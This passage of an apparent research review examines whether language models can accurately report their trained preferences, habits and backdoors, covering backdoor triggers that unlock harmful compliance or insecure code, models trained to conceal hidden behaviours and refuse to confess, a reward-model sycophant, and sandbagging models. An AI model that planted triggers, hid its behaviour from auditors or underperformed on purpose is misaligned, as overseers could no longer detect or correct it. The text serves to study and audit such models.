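where $c_i^{(k)}$ is what the component would add at full strength and $g_i^{(k)}$ is the gradient, both measured with the adapter at strength $k$. The gradient describes how quickly the model's output approaches or departs from the output it gives with the adapter fully on. For choices, the relevant output is the letter "A" or "B". For reports, it is the digits and minus signs of the five weights. The researchers averaged the scores over 50 prompts for each task.

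This produced two long lists of scores for every adapter, one for choosing and one for reporting. To compare them, the researchers used cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Suppose an adapter had only three components, with scores of 4, 3 and 0 for choosing. If their scores for reporting were 8, 6 and 0, the similarity would be 1, because only the proportions count. Reporting scores of 4, 0 and 3 would give .64, and scores of 0, 0 and 5 would give 0, because the two tasks would have no component in common.

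The average similarity was .34 for the accurate adapters and .08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of .26 (95% interval .16 to .36). When the scores were added up within each layer, layer 38 mattered most for reporting in both groups. It also mattered most for choosing in the accurate adapters, but in the inaccurate ones choosing depended most on layer 49. This fits the idea that reports draw on much the same region in both groups and that only the accurate adapters use that region to store the preferences behind their choices.

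The difference does not depend on how strictly the researchers selected the adapters. With all the filters removed and ten randomly chosen pairs, it was .21 (.09 to .33). However, it varies with the number of measurements averaged between off and on. With one measurement, the difference was only .06 and could have been zero. With three it was .10, and with four or more it stayed between .26 and .31.

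Atkinson and colleagues believe they are the first to show that one can test whether a report and a behaviour share a cause without evaluating what the report claims. The basic comparison is older. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) proposed measuring how much each input word contributes to a model's answer and to its explanation, on the grounds that a faithful explanation must use the input much as the answer does. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria extended this to the model's internal layers in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024). They applied activation patching to both the answer and the explanation, and measured faithfulness as the cosine similarity of the results. But they had no planted causes, so they could not check whether explanations with high scores were more often true. Atkinson and colleagues could, and that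 check is their main advance.

### Testing one task with the other's components

Similar scores do not guarantee that the same components will perform both tasks. Hanna and colleagues compared the components GPT-2 small uses to complete "Tirana, the capital of" with those it uses to complete a category prompt, "diamonds, and other". The two sets overlapped by 58%. The category components recovered 61% of the performance on the capital task, but the capital components recovered only 20% on the category task. Hanna and colleagues conclude that when the overlap is moderate, researchers should test each task's components directly on the other task.

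Atkinson and colleagues ran such a test. They ranked the weight matrices in each small adapter by their attribution scores on one task, switched on only the top few and gave the model the other task. Their measure of success was

$$\text{share recovered} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{full adapter}, \text{top } k \text{ matrices})}{D(\text{full adapter}, \text{backbone alone})}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A value of 1 means that the chosen matrices reproduce the full adapter's effect on the output. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share.

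This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores because it involves switching parts of the model on and off. It also guards against errors in the scores. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, found that the weaker gradient methods rank some components very differently from direct interventions. But they also found that, in the Llama model they tested, the more closely two tasks' scores correlated, the better the components chosen for one task worked on the other, which supports comparing scores across tasks. They obtained these scores by a different method, which learns the ranking through training.

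However, when Atkinson and colleagues switched on randomly chosen matrices in the cross-task test, the accurate adapters again recovered more than the inaccurate ones. They regard this as consistent with greater sharing of weights between the tasks, but sharing isn't needed to explain it, because a random choice of matrices contains no information about the other task. The effect of the accurate adapters may be spread over more matrices, or be easier to reproduce from a few. Either would also improve these adapters' results in the main test. Ranking the matrices on choices and also testing them on choices would help to check this. If the accurate adapters needed far fewer matrices there too, part of their 8-to-12-fold advantage would not be due to sharing.

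### The early and late backbones

In these comparisons, all the accurate adapters use the backbone from step 3,000, and all the inaccurate ones use the backbone from step 1,000. The later backbone, with three times as much training, made better choices and stored its preferences in earlier layers. It may also have been better at recognising the task and moving information about a character to where the model uses it, which would make it easier for a small adapter to add a new character.

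Atkinson and colleagues used two backbones because they needed a reliable way to produce both kinds of adapter. If their hypothesis is right, the later backbone makes reports accurate by letting both tasks use the same preferences. But any other change between steps 1,000 and 3,000 that affected both similarity and accuracy could produce the same figures. Removing the filters doesn't rule this out, because those ten pairs also compare the early backbone with the late one.

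An analysis in an appendix avoids the problem by using only one model. The checkpoint from step 1,000 reported some characters' preferences much better than others', even though its average accuracy was low. The researchers calculated the similarity between choosing and reporting for each of the checkpoint's 100 characters, without adding a small adapter. Characters with higher similarity tended to have more accurate reports, but the correlation was only .197 (95% interval .006 to .375), so similarity accounts for about 4% of the variance in accuracy. The researchers call this "a sign of life rather than a standalone finding".

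The true relationship could be stronger, because each character's accuracy is a correlation over only five attributes and is bound to be noisy. The relationship could also come from conventional associations the model had before training. Some characters' random targets happen to agree with common sense, and for them the model may use those associations both to choose and to report. These characters would have accurate reports and high similarity even if the reports had no link to a newly learned preference.

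The researchers could make a better comparison by measuring attribution similarity in some Gemma-4 runs that learned the choices equally well but differed greatly in their reports. They could also compare the 14B model trained on its first 20 layers with the one trained on its last 20. If similarity predicted accuracy in these cases, the amount of training would no longer be an obvious alternative explanation. Until then, there is better evidence that the location of preferences contributes to accurate reports than that attribution similarity can be used to test for them.

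### What shared weights could show about grounding

Atkinson and colleagues treat it as evidence of grounding when a model's choices and reports share an immediate cause. A shared cause does count against a causal bypass in which the reports come from a separately stored statement such as "Samsa dislikes noise". In that case, choosing and reporting would depend on different components, and the similarity between the two tasks would be low.

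A model's choices and reports can share a cause without the reports describing how the model decides. Suppose the adapter stores a single association between Samsa, noise and badness, which one part of the network uses to choose a washing machine and another part turns into a number. If this association is the preference, the report is grounded in it. But the model was asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute while deciding, and that weighing may happen later in the network. Damage to those later layers could then change the choices without changing the reports, which would still describe the stored preference correctly but would be wrong about the decision.

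Researchers could separate the two by disturbing only the weighing and checking whether the reports changed to match. The cross-task test can't do this because it measures how closely the output resembles the full adapter's, not whether the reports change with the choices.

Similarity could also be high when the reports are false. Attribution scores measure how much a component affects the output, but not whether it makes the report accurate. A model could draw on the correct preferences in the shared weights and still report every one with its sign reversed. Atkinson and colleagues' claim that high similarity is sufficient evidence of accuracy therefore seems too strong. The 4B and 8B models would be a natural place to check this, because their reports tend to be reversed.

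The opposite case is an adapter with accurate reports and low similarity. The researchers suggest that it might be a "correct confabulator", which reports the truth without relying on the preference that guides its choices. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* gives the human example of someone who has read *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. They may correctly say that they are using the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) because they know that people generally do, without noticing it at work. An adapter cannot learn random weights from general knowledge, so to be a correct confabulator it would need a separately stored description of them.

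The 32 may include several such adapters. Similarity varied widely in the accurate group, with a mean of .34 and a standard deviation of .26. If the scores were normally distributed, about five of the accurate adapters would fall below .08, the average for the inaccurate ones. But a low score could equally come from errors in the attribution method, and Atkinson and colleagues do not count it as strong evidence against a report.

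For the same reason, they say that their method distinguishes groups of models but not individual ones. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, a randomly chosen accurate adapter would have a higher similarity than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time, but someone auditing a single model with a similarity of .2 could not tell which group it belonged to.

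## Trained habits and backdoor triggers that models are asked to describe

The preference experiments asked models for numbers, but a developer is more likely to want a policy described in words, such as "I write insecure code" or "I behave differently when I see a certain phrase". Betley and colleagues found that their model trained to take risks called itself risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, trained on insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure". *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains adapters to draw out such descriptions, calls the ability unreliable without that training.

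### The smallest change that produces a self-description

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models to find out how little training was enough. They trained Gemma-2-9B to take gambles, such as choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write code with security holes. They trained Gemma-2-27B to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a target word (here "ring" or "spring") without saying it first or giving away its aim.

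The questions were mostly short. The code model had to answer in one word whether it wrote secure or insecure code, and the risk model had to rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. The game model's tasks included picking, from a list of ten words, the one it had been trained to make the user say. The score is the share of answers classified as self-aware.

To keep the change small, the researchers used a LoRA adapter of rank 1 on a single matrix in a single layer. An adapter of rank $r$ changes the output of a matrix $W$ from $Wx$ to

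$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA\right)x$$

where $x$ is the input, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$, so the adapter adds $\alpha\, b\,(a \cdot x)$. The input affects only the number $a \cdot x$. The adapter can therefore push harder, more gently or backwards, but always along the line $b$. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns, this means training 14,000 numbers instead of 40 million.

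The researchers then replaced the adapter with a steering vector that they added at constant strength. They obtained one version by recording what the adapter changed at the last 20 words or word fragments of a text and taking the main direction of those changes. They trained another version from scratch by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\log P(Y \mid X; v)$$

where $X$ is a prompt from the training set, $Y$ is the answer they wanted and $v$ is the vector. This formula rewards the vector only for making the trained answers more likely. It contains nothing about self-description.

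| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter on all layers | 1.00 | .82 | .72 | .68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | .85 | .66 | .56 |
| Vector extracted from the adapter | 1.00 | .76 | .64 | .53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | .87 | .66 | .61 |

The vectors did about as well as the rank-1 adapter, which fell clearly behind the large adapter only in the game. The rank-1 scores are slightly inflated because the researchers tried different layers and reported the best one for each behaviour. A bigger problem is that they give no scores for the original models, which might also do well on some questions. Guessing would get the question about secure code right half the time, and one question about the game tells the model that the user has said "ring" and asks how it feels.

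The scores also measure only what the models said about themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues write that a single vector recovers the full behavioural effect, but their tables do not include how often the steered models gambled or wrote insecure code. The directly trained vector presumably changed these behaviours, since the researchers trained it to do so, but the size of the change cannot be determined from the published figures.

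### Whether self-awareness has a direction of its own

The researchers conclude that behavioural self-awareness is a linear feature, meaning that a model shows more or less of it as you add more or less of a single direction, and that each domain has its own direction. If the vectors that make a model describe itself correctly carried something like general self-awareness, they would be much the same for every behaviour. To test this, the researchers trained separate copies of the Qwen model on risky choices and insecure code and compared the resulting vectors. The cosine similarities ranged from -.27 to .19, and most were close to zero. Vectors from the risk model produced scores of only .18 to .22 on questions about code, and vectors from the code model produced scores of .10 or .11 on questions about risk.

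The similarity figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained vectors to make a model treat a code name as the same mathematical function, changing only the random starting point, and the resulting vectors had low similarity to one another. Two vectors can therefore have the same effect while pointing in quite different directions. For stronger evidence, Bozoukov and colleagues would need to show that two risk vectors resemble each other more than a risk vector resembles a code vector.

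They also removed from each risk vector any part that lay along a code vector, and the scores stayed between .92 and 1.00. But this test could hardly have failed, because even at the largest similarity, -.27, the removal leaves a vector with 96% of its original length. The test with swapped vectors is more informative, though without scores for the original model it is unclear whether .2 shows a little transfer or none.

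If the vectors really are unrelated, that would suggest that each one carries a topic, such as risk or insecure code, and that the model's answers about itself change because the topic is now prominent. The model could still have a general ability to examine itself. That ability would presumably be in the original weights, where it could detect a risk vector in one model and a code vector in another.

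### One push with two effects

Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence of what the vectors contain. They took the vector extracted from a model trained to avoid risk and checked which words it would make more likely if fed directly into the last step of the network, where the model picks its next word. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several other languages. They suggest that the original model already had a representation of caution that many parts of the network use, and that fine-tuning only amplified it.

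A simplified model shows how this could produce a correct report. Let $h$ be the model's activations, and suppose one part of the network scores the risky option as $w_c \cdot h$ while another scores the answer "I am bold" as $w_s \cdot h$. Adding the vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the two scores by

$$\alpha\,(w_c \cdot v) \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha\,(w_s \cdot v)$$

Suppose adding a vector makes a model gamble more and also call itself bolder. Reversing the vector reverses both effects, so the self-report depends causally on the vector, as grounding requires. But the network doesn't use anything it computes while choosing to produce that report. Similarly, a few drinks can make someone bet more and talk more boldly even if they pay no attention to their bets.

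A model could correctly report a lasting tendency to take risks and still give the wrong reason for a particular decision. For example, a model steered towards risk might take one gamble because the odds were excellent. When asked why, it could still answer that it likes risk, because the steering vector would push it towards that answer whatever the actual reason for the choice.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* draws a more favourable conclusion, suggesting that because a single added vector can be enough for self-description, the mechanism may be related to the one that lets models detect injected concepts. The two interventions are alike, but Lindsey requires an introspective report to be more than a direct translation of a state into language, as when an impulse to say "love" produces talk of love. If a vector favours the word "cautious" and makes a model call itself cautious,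 the self-description may be only such a translation.

One could test this by asking the steered model to describe someone else. If a risk vector also makes it describe a timid accountant as a risk-taker, the vector promotes the idea of risk whoever the subject is. If the vector changes only what the model says about itself, the direct-translation account would also have to explain that difference. Neither Bozoukov and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a comparison.

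### When later training reverses the behaviour

Narrow fine-tuning can make a model harmful much more generally, an effect called emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 samples of insecure code, both of which can cause this effect. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to undo the damage.

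At each stage, the models rated themselves on six scales, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. They did this in four ways, one of which was indirect. In that one, a model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages that stood for the two traits. The average self-rating, from 0 (good) to 1 (bad), rose from .04 to .53 after the harmful training and fell to .19 after the repair. Nobody had written the general harmfulness into the trivia answers. It was a by-product of training, so this case is closer to a native reason than the risk experiments are.

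A shared direction could also explain these results. If training amplifies something like a villainous character, that character will both give harmful advice and call itself evil. Harmfulness and self-ratings should then also fall together, but in the trivia models self-rated harmfulness dropped from .62 to .14 while measured harmfulness dropped only from .71 to .43. The largest model's measured harmfulness did fall to .18, but the two smaller models had largely stopped describing themselves as harmful while their answers remained much worse.

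This pattern would worry anyone who relied on self-reports to check a repair, but part of it may come from the measurement. Vaugrante and colleagues collected ten answers to each provocative prompt and counted only the most harmful. A model that answered harmfully one time in ten would be counted as harmful on about 65% of prompts, although a mild self-rating would describe its usual behaviour fairly well. Scoring all ten answers would show how much of the gap between self-ratings and behaviour is real.

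### Recognizing a backdoor and naming its trigger

A taste for risk affects every gamble, but a backdoor stays hidden until the right input comes along. Formally, take a set of prompts $c$, a trigger $s$ and a test $\Psi$ that equals 1 when a response $r$ shows the planted behaviour. The model has a backdoor if

$$P(\Psi(r) = 1 \mid c \text{ with } s) \ge \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad P(\Psi(r) = 1 \mid c) \le \lambda$$

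where $\alpha$ is much larger than $\lambda$. The definition comes from Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*. In one of their models the behaviour appeared 100% of the time with the trigger and 2.5% without it. In another the gap was much smaller, 54% against 17%.

A model could recognize that it has a backdoor, or it could name the trigger. Whether it has a backdoor is a yes-or-no question, so a blind guess has even odds of being right. If the trigger is one word from a vocabulary of 50,000, a blind guess at the trigger has a 1 in 50,000 chance, and if it is four words in a fixed order, there are about six billion billion possibilities.

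Naming the trigger is also hard because training goes only from trigger to behaviour. The model learns to recognise the trigger when it reads it, but never has to write the trigger given the behaviour. Language models often fail to reverse what they have learned, which researchers call the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that depends on "B is A".

Even detecting the trigger and acting on it can be separate processes inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models continue English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing other features, in the residual stream, could stop the switch.

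Models can also find it hard to recognise that they have a backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks when a trigger was present and play safe otherwise. It did this almost perfectly on new examples, but did worse than the original model on questions about having a backdoor. With a steering vector, the model also responded correctly to the trigger but reported the backdoor poorly. This seems odd at first, because the researchers added the same vector whether or not the trigger was there.

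They suggest that the vector changes which earlier words the model attends to just before it answers. When the trigger is present, the model picks up information from it that happens to favour risk. Their evidence, which they call preliminary, is that the backdoor stopped working when they restored the original model's attention queries (the vectors used to select which earlier words to attend to) at every layer.

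If they are right, this may also explain the poor reports. An ordinary risk vector is active when the model answers questions about itself, so it can influence those answers. In the backdoored model, much of the push towards risk comes from the trigger, and that part of the push is absent when the question doesn't contain the trigger.

### Rewarding guesses that reproduce the behaviour

Shen and colleagues trained models specifically to name their triggers. They planted five backdoors, four in Llama-3.1-8B and one in a 7B coding model from the Qwen family:

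- a single word that makes the model comply with harmful requests
- an odd two-word phrase with the same effect, planted with harmless questions and agreeable answers so that the training data would look innocent
- four short words that, in the right order, free the model from an instruction to stay on one subject
- a statement about the date that makes the model write insecure code
- a symbol repeated ten times that makes it produce gibberish

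To measure awareness, the researchers described what a backdoor is and what effect this one would have, showed the model a request without the trigger and asked it to propose one. They took five guesses per request and kept the one closest to the truth. Closeness is the overlap between a guess $s'$ and the real trigger $s$:

$$J(s', s) = \frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

A guess with three of the trigger's four words and one wrong word would score 3/5, or 0.6, because the guess and the trigger together contain five different words.

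After ordinary backdoor training, the models scored essentially zero. The researchers then tried reversal training, in which they reversed each training example and asked the model which question could have led to a given response. Betley and colleagues had some success with this on larger models, but it barely helped these smaller ones. Even with 200 guesses per request, the two models the researchers tested this way scored only .02 and .042.

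The next stage used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. The researchers could not reward correct triggers directly, since a real auditor wouldn't know them. Instead they attached each guess to ten requests, gave these to a frozen copy of the backdoored model and had a judge measure how often the bad behaviour appeared. If $E$ is this success rate and $L$ is a score that favours short guesses, the reward is

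$$R = \frac{E + E \cdot L}{2}$$

A one-word guess has $L = 1$, so it scores .8 if it works 80% of the time. A five-word guess that works equally often has $L = .9$ and scores .76. A short guess that never works scores 0.

Before this stage, no model scored above .008 on the awareness measure with five guesses. Afterwards, scores ranged from about .54 to 1.00. The model with the gibberish backdoor scored lowest. It proposed five repetitions of the symbol instead of ten, but the shorter version also worked and earns a higher reward, so the low score somewhat understates the model's awareness.

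In four of the five cases, the reward rose quickly from near zero to a high level. For the single-word backdoor, it reached about 0.8 in roughly the first 20 training steps. The coding model improved more gradually because it kept finding phrases other than the planted trigger that also led to insecure code.

Such substitutes seem to be common. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful responses in backdoored models. Conversely, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which presents a method for finding backdoors, turned up phrases closely related to the trigger of a publicly released model, but none of them activated the backdoor. Shen and colleagues reward the model for phrases that work and then score it on how closely its phrases resemble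 the trigger, and these two measures can disagree.

When the researchers retrained the models to respond safely to the recovered triggers, the real triggers' success rate fell from between 54% and 100% to about 5% or less. Retraining on triggers found by an outside search that used the model's gradients left the rates between 36% and 100%.

### Self-knowledge or a search with feedback

Shen and colleagues describe the result as emerging self-awareness and compare the jump to an "aha" moment, but the procedure is also a search. In each of ten passes, a model makes eight guesses for each of 100 requests, or around 8,000 guesses in total, and the researchers test each guess on ten requests.

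The jump is expected when such a search first succeeds. The model makes eight guesses for each request, and the learning method measures each guess's advantage in standard deviations from the group's average. If one guess works and seven fail equally, the successful one gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get -.38. The researchers also kept a buffer of promising guesses and substituted them for 10% of the model's new ones, so that a lucky guess was not lost. In a test with a different trigger, the jump did not occur without the buffer, and the reward levelled off at about .3.

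A blind search would still have almost no chance of finding some of these triggers in 8,000 tries. In the further test, the trigger was an arbitrary phrase unrelated to the task, yet the model produced it 13 times without the buffer. That is far too often for chance, so the model must have had information about the phrase.

The information most likely came from reversal training. Reversing a poisoned example puts the trigger in the answer that the model must learn to write, and each model saw at least 1,000 of these reversed examples, four times each. Without reversal training, the reinforcement learning failed, even though the model had the backdoor and received the same kind of feedback. Practice in writing the trigger apparently made the difference. This looks like a causal bypass, in which the model recalls a phrase from its training text without examining how the phrase affects it.

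Reversal training also weakens any claim to privileged access, because it requires the poisoned dataset. Someone who has that dataset and can recognise the bad behaviour could search for text shared by the prompts that lead to it. The outside search that Shen and colleagues used for comparison did not use the dataset.

Researchers could separate recall from knowledge of the backdoor by training a clean model on only the reversed examples, so that it had practised writing the trigger but did not react to it. They would need to check that these examples had not planted a backdoor in it, then reward its guesses according to how well they worked on the backdoored model. If the clean model named the trigger as quickly as the backdoored one, having the backdoor would contribute nothing to the report.

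Another control would be to test a model without a backdoor for false positives, which the researchers don't report doing. Such a model should be able to say it has no backdoor, but the instructions don't allow that answer. They ask the model to work out whether it has a backdoor, but also require it to propose exactly one trigger.

All 100 requests have the same correct answer, so by the end of the training a model may simply have learned to give that answer whenever someone asks about triggers. The most direct check would be to then remove the backdoor, or replace its trigger with a new one, and ask again without further rewards. A model that still named the old trigger would be repeating a learned answer. If it named the new one, its report would depend on its current backdoor, provided that the retraining had not also taught it to write the new trigger.

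## Introspection adapters that make fine-tuned models state their trained behaviour

Shen and colleagues had to train each backdoored model separately to name its trigger. It would be more useful to have one adapter that an auditor could attach to any fine-tuned version of a model before asking what it had learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Keshav Shenoy and colleagues tried to build one by making 682 model organisms from the same original model, each with a known behaviour, and training a single LoRA adapter to make them state their behaviours. The adapter also works on some models that other researchers had trained not to disclose their behaviours, but models with the adapter often report behaviours they don't have.

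### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) had introduced the basic idea in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, under the name Diff Interpretation Tuning, where a "diff" is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. They fine-tuned small open models to bring up hidden topics only after a secret code. For example, one version of Qwen3-8B worked basketball into its answers if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432" and otherwise behaved normally.

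The researchers made 4,760 such diffs, each with its own topic, and used 4,660 of them to train one adapter to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the other 100, a judge model gave Qwen3-4B's answers an average score of 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. An outside model that guessed the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. When each question began with the secret code, its guesses scored 4.73, about as well as the adapter.

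A second adapter learned to state the headline behind a set of invented news stories, and scored 4.22. When Goel and colleagues tested each adapter on the other's task, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22, where 1 is the minimum. They attribute the drop to training data that was too small and too uniform. Each adapter was trained on one question and one kind of answer, so it could learn to identify a topic or a news event without learning to describe behaviour in general.

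The method also failed on triggers. Adapters trained to report the secret code got none of 100 right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues tentatively compare the task to recovering a password from a scrambled copy, which is much harder than checking a password against that copy.

### One adapter for hundreds of models

Shenoy and colleagues used larger models, planted a much wider range of behaviours and added a second training stage to discourage invented reports. They consider model size the most important of these changes. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

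| Category | Models | Example of a planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Brings up tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors, but only when asked to fix spelling |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down the risk of fire |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
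| Obscured harmful habits | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, often alongside harmless quirks |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Gets maths questions right only when given a password |

The main adapter used only the first six categories, which contain 598 of the models.

One of the quirks is to add a caution label to every sentence, listing imaginary hazards and the protective gear they require. To plant a quirk like this, the researchers told a model to behave that way and collected its responses to ordinary requests. Another model discarded responses that didn't follow the instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the rest, mixed with 500 normal responses, so that it would add the labels without being told to. They froze the resulting behaviour adapter and wrote down the correct self-report, roughly "I add a caution label to each sentence".

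In the next step, they attached both the frozen behaviour adapter and the new introspection adapter to the original model. They asked whether it had any unusual characteristics and adjusted only the introspection adapter, to make the correct report more likely. If $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ the behaviour adapter of organism $i$ and $A$ the introspection adapter, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\mathbb{E}_{(i,x,y)}\big[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\big]$$

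where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the correct report, $\oplus$ means attaching an adapter and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over organisms and questions. The loss is high when the model gives the correct report a low probability. The next organism might be the one that brings up tidal pools. The question can be the same, but the correct report is different, and only $\Delta_i$ has changed. The adapter can't do well on both by memorising an answer, so it has to make the answer depend on $\Delta_i$.

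An adapter trained only in this way still invents reports for organisms it hasn't seen. The researchers therefore kept 10% of the behaviours out of the first stage, had the adapter describe those organisms and asked a judge model to score each description from 1 to 10. The judge's instructions include an example for the caution-label quirk, in which a description that mentions safety precautions and protective gear gets 8 and one about wearing steel-toed boots when discussing construction hazards gets 6.

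They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The better description had to score at least 7 and beat the other by at least 2, so the two examples above would just qualify as a pair. Other pairs set the true description against descriptions of unrelated behaviours. For a better description $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, the standard DPO loss is

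$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_A(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{p_A(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the true description becomes more likely relative to the invented one. The first stage only gives the adapter correct reports to imitate, whereas DPO also shows it which reports to avoid. In a comparison on the same organisms, adding DPO improved accuracy on new behaviours from the training categories and improved it more on models from elsewhere.

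Some organisms never learned their behaviour. Several with rare quirks never showed them in testing, but the researchers still trained the adapter to report those quirks. Leaving these organisms out made no significant difference to the results, but including them trains the adapter to report what was in an organism's training data, whether or not the organism acts on it. Plunkett and colleagues' use of target weights raised the same problem.

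### Not knowing and not saying

A model that doesn't mention its behaviour may be unable to describe it, or it may have learned not to. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that helps separate these possibilities. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or presenting fake solutions to impossible programming problems. Half learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Each model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods.

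Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before that last training step, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stronger of the two kinds of training, which explicitly penalised confessions, the rates were about 2% and 1%. The models trained on documents had read descriptions of their own behaviour and could repeat them. They could probably still do so after their confession rate fell, because the training discouraged confessions and left the behaviour in place.

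The 9% figure is harder to interpret. Nobody had yet discouraged these models from disclosing their behaviour, but 91% of their answers still did not contain a correct description of it. That alone doesn't show whether the models lacked information about their behaviour or had it but gave a stock answer that chatbots learn to give about themselves, such as "I try to be helpful".

With the introspection adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once. These included at least 22 of the 28 models trained on conversations, so the adapter does more than retrieve descriptions that the models had read.

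One correct description per model is an easy standard to meet, though. If an adapter named the right behaviour by luck in 2% of its answers, 100 answers would include at least one correct description 87% of the time. The grading instructions were also lenient. If a model withholds information from people who might harm animals, the instructions accept a claim that it brings up animal welfare in every discussion as a correct report. One could check for lucky guesses by counting how often the adapter attributes each behaviour to models that have one of the other 13.

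The benchmark's standard test is closer to a real audit. An investigator agent, also a language model, questions the target using a tool and submits ten guesses. An attempt succeeds if any guess is right, and the agent gets 16 attempts at each model. With the introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses the model's internals.

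The adapter's lead may be smaller than that, perhaps about one point. In the revised version of their paper, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool in which a second model writes the beginnings of many texts and the target continues them without the usual chat formatting. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because they come from different versions of the benchmark.

This rival tool works mainly by getting around the models' training against confessing. It found the behaviour in 87% of attempts on document-trained models with the milder version of that training, and in 83% with the stronger version. These models learned their behaviour from plain text and learned to hide it when answering as a chatbot, so removing the chat format reveals much of the behaviour again. For conversation-trained models with the stronger training, none of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues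 tried beat ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 points. Success on this group would be the best evidence of self-knowledge, but the average of 59% combines this group with much easier cases.

### Symptoms without the objective

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the reward-model sycophant, an open copy of a model that researchers at Anthropic had built for an earlier auditing exercise. A reward model is an automatic grader that scores a language model's answers during training. The sycophant had learned 52 behaviours that exploit biases in such graders, and further training had taught it to conceal that it had them. In its answers to 100 general questions, it disclosed 2 of the 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 was a behaviour it had generalised to without direct training.

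The sycophant never reported trying to score well with a reward model, the objective behind all 52 behaviours. The researchers suggest that current adapters can bring out many of a model's behaviours without necessarily revealing their common cause. The sycophant may still have information about its objective, because little in the adapter's training favoured reporting one. The correct reports used in training mostly described a single habit, and an adapter that has learned to answer "I do X" will tend to do so even when "I do X because of Y" would be more informative. Training on model organisms with several habits and a stated common purpose would show whether adapters can't recover the objective or just haven't learned to report it.

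The test on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was harder. The UK AI Security Institute had run an exercise in which one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to catch them, and none of ten detection methods was reliable. Shenoy and colleagues took two of these models and attached an adapter whose training had included sandbagging models. 33.0% of the two models' answers then described the model as sandbagging in some form, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

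The details were mostly wrong. A typical answer was that the model would get questions about current events wrong unless the user gave a password, which is how the sandbagging organisms in the training set behave. The researchers also note that the two models may resemble those organisms in some way unrelated to sandbagging, and that there was no well-behaved Llama 70B model as a control. Asking more questions wouldn't help much, because it would only measure the same two models more precisely. At best, a doubled rate of sandbagging claims is a reason to look more closely at a model.

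The adapter also gave useful warnings about models covertly fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, but it did not reveal how the attack worked.

### Larger models and more varied training

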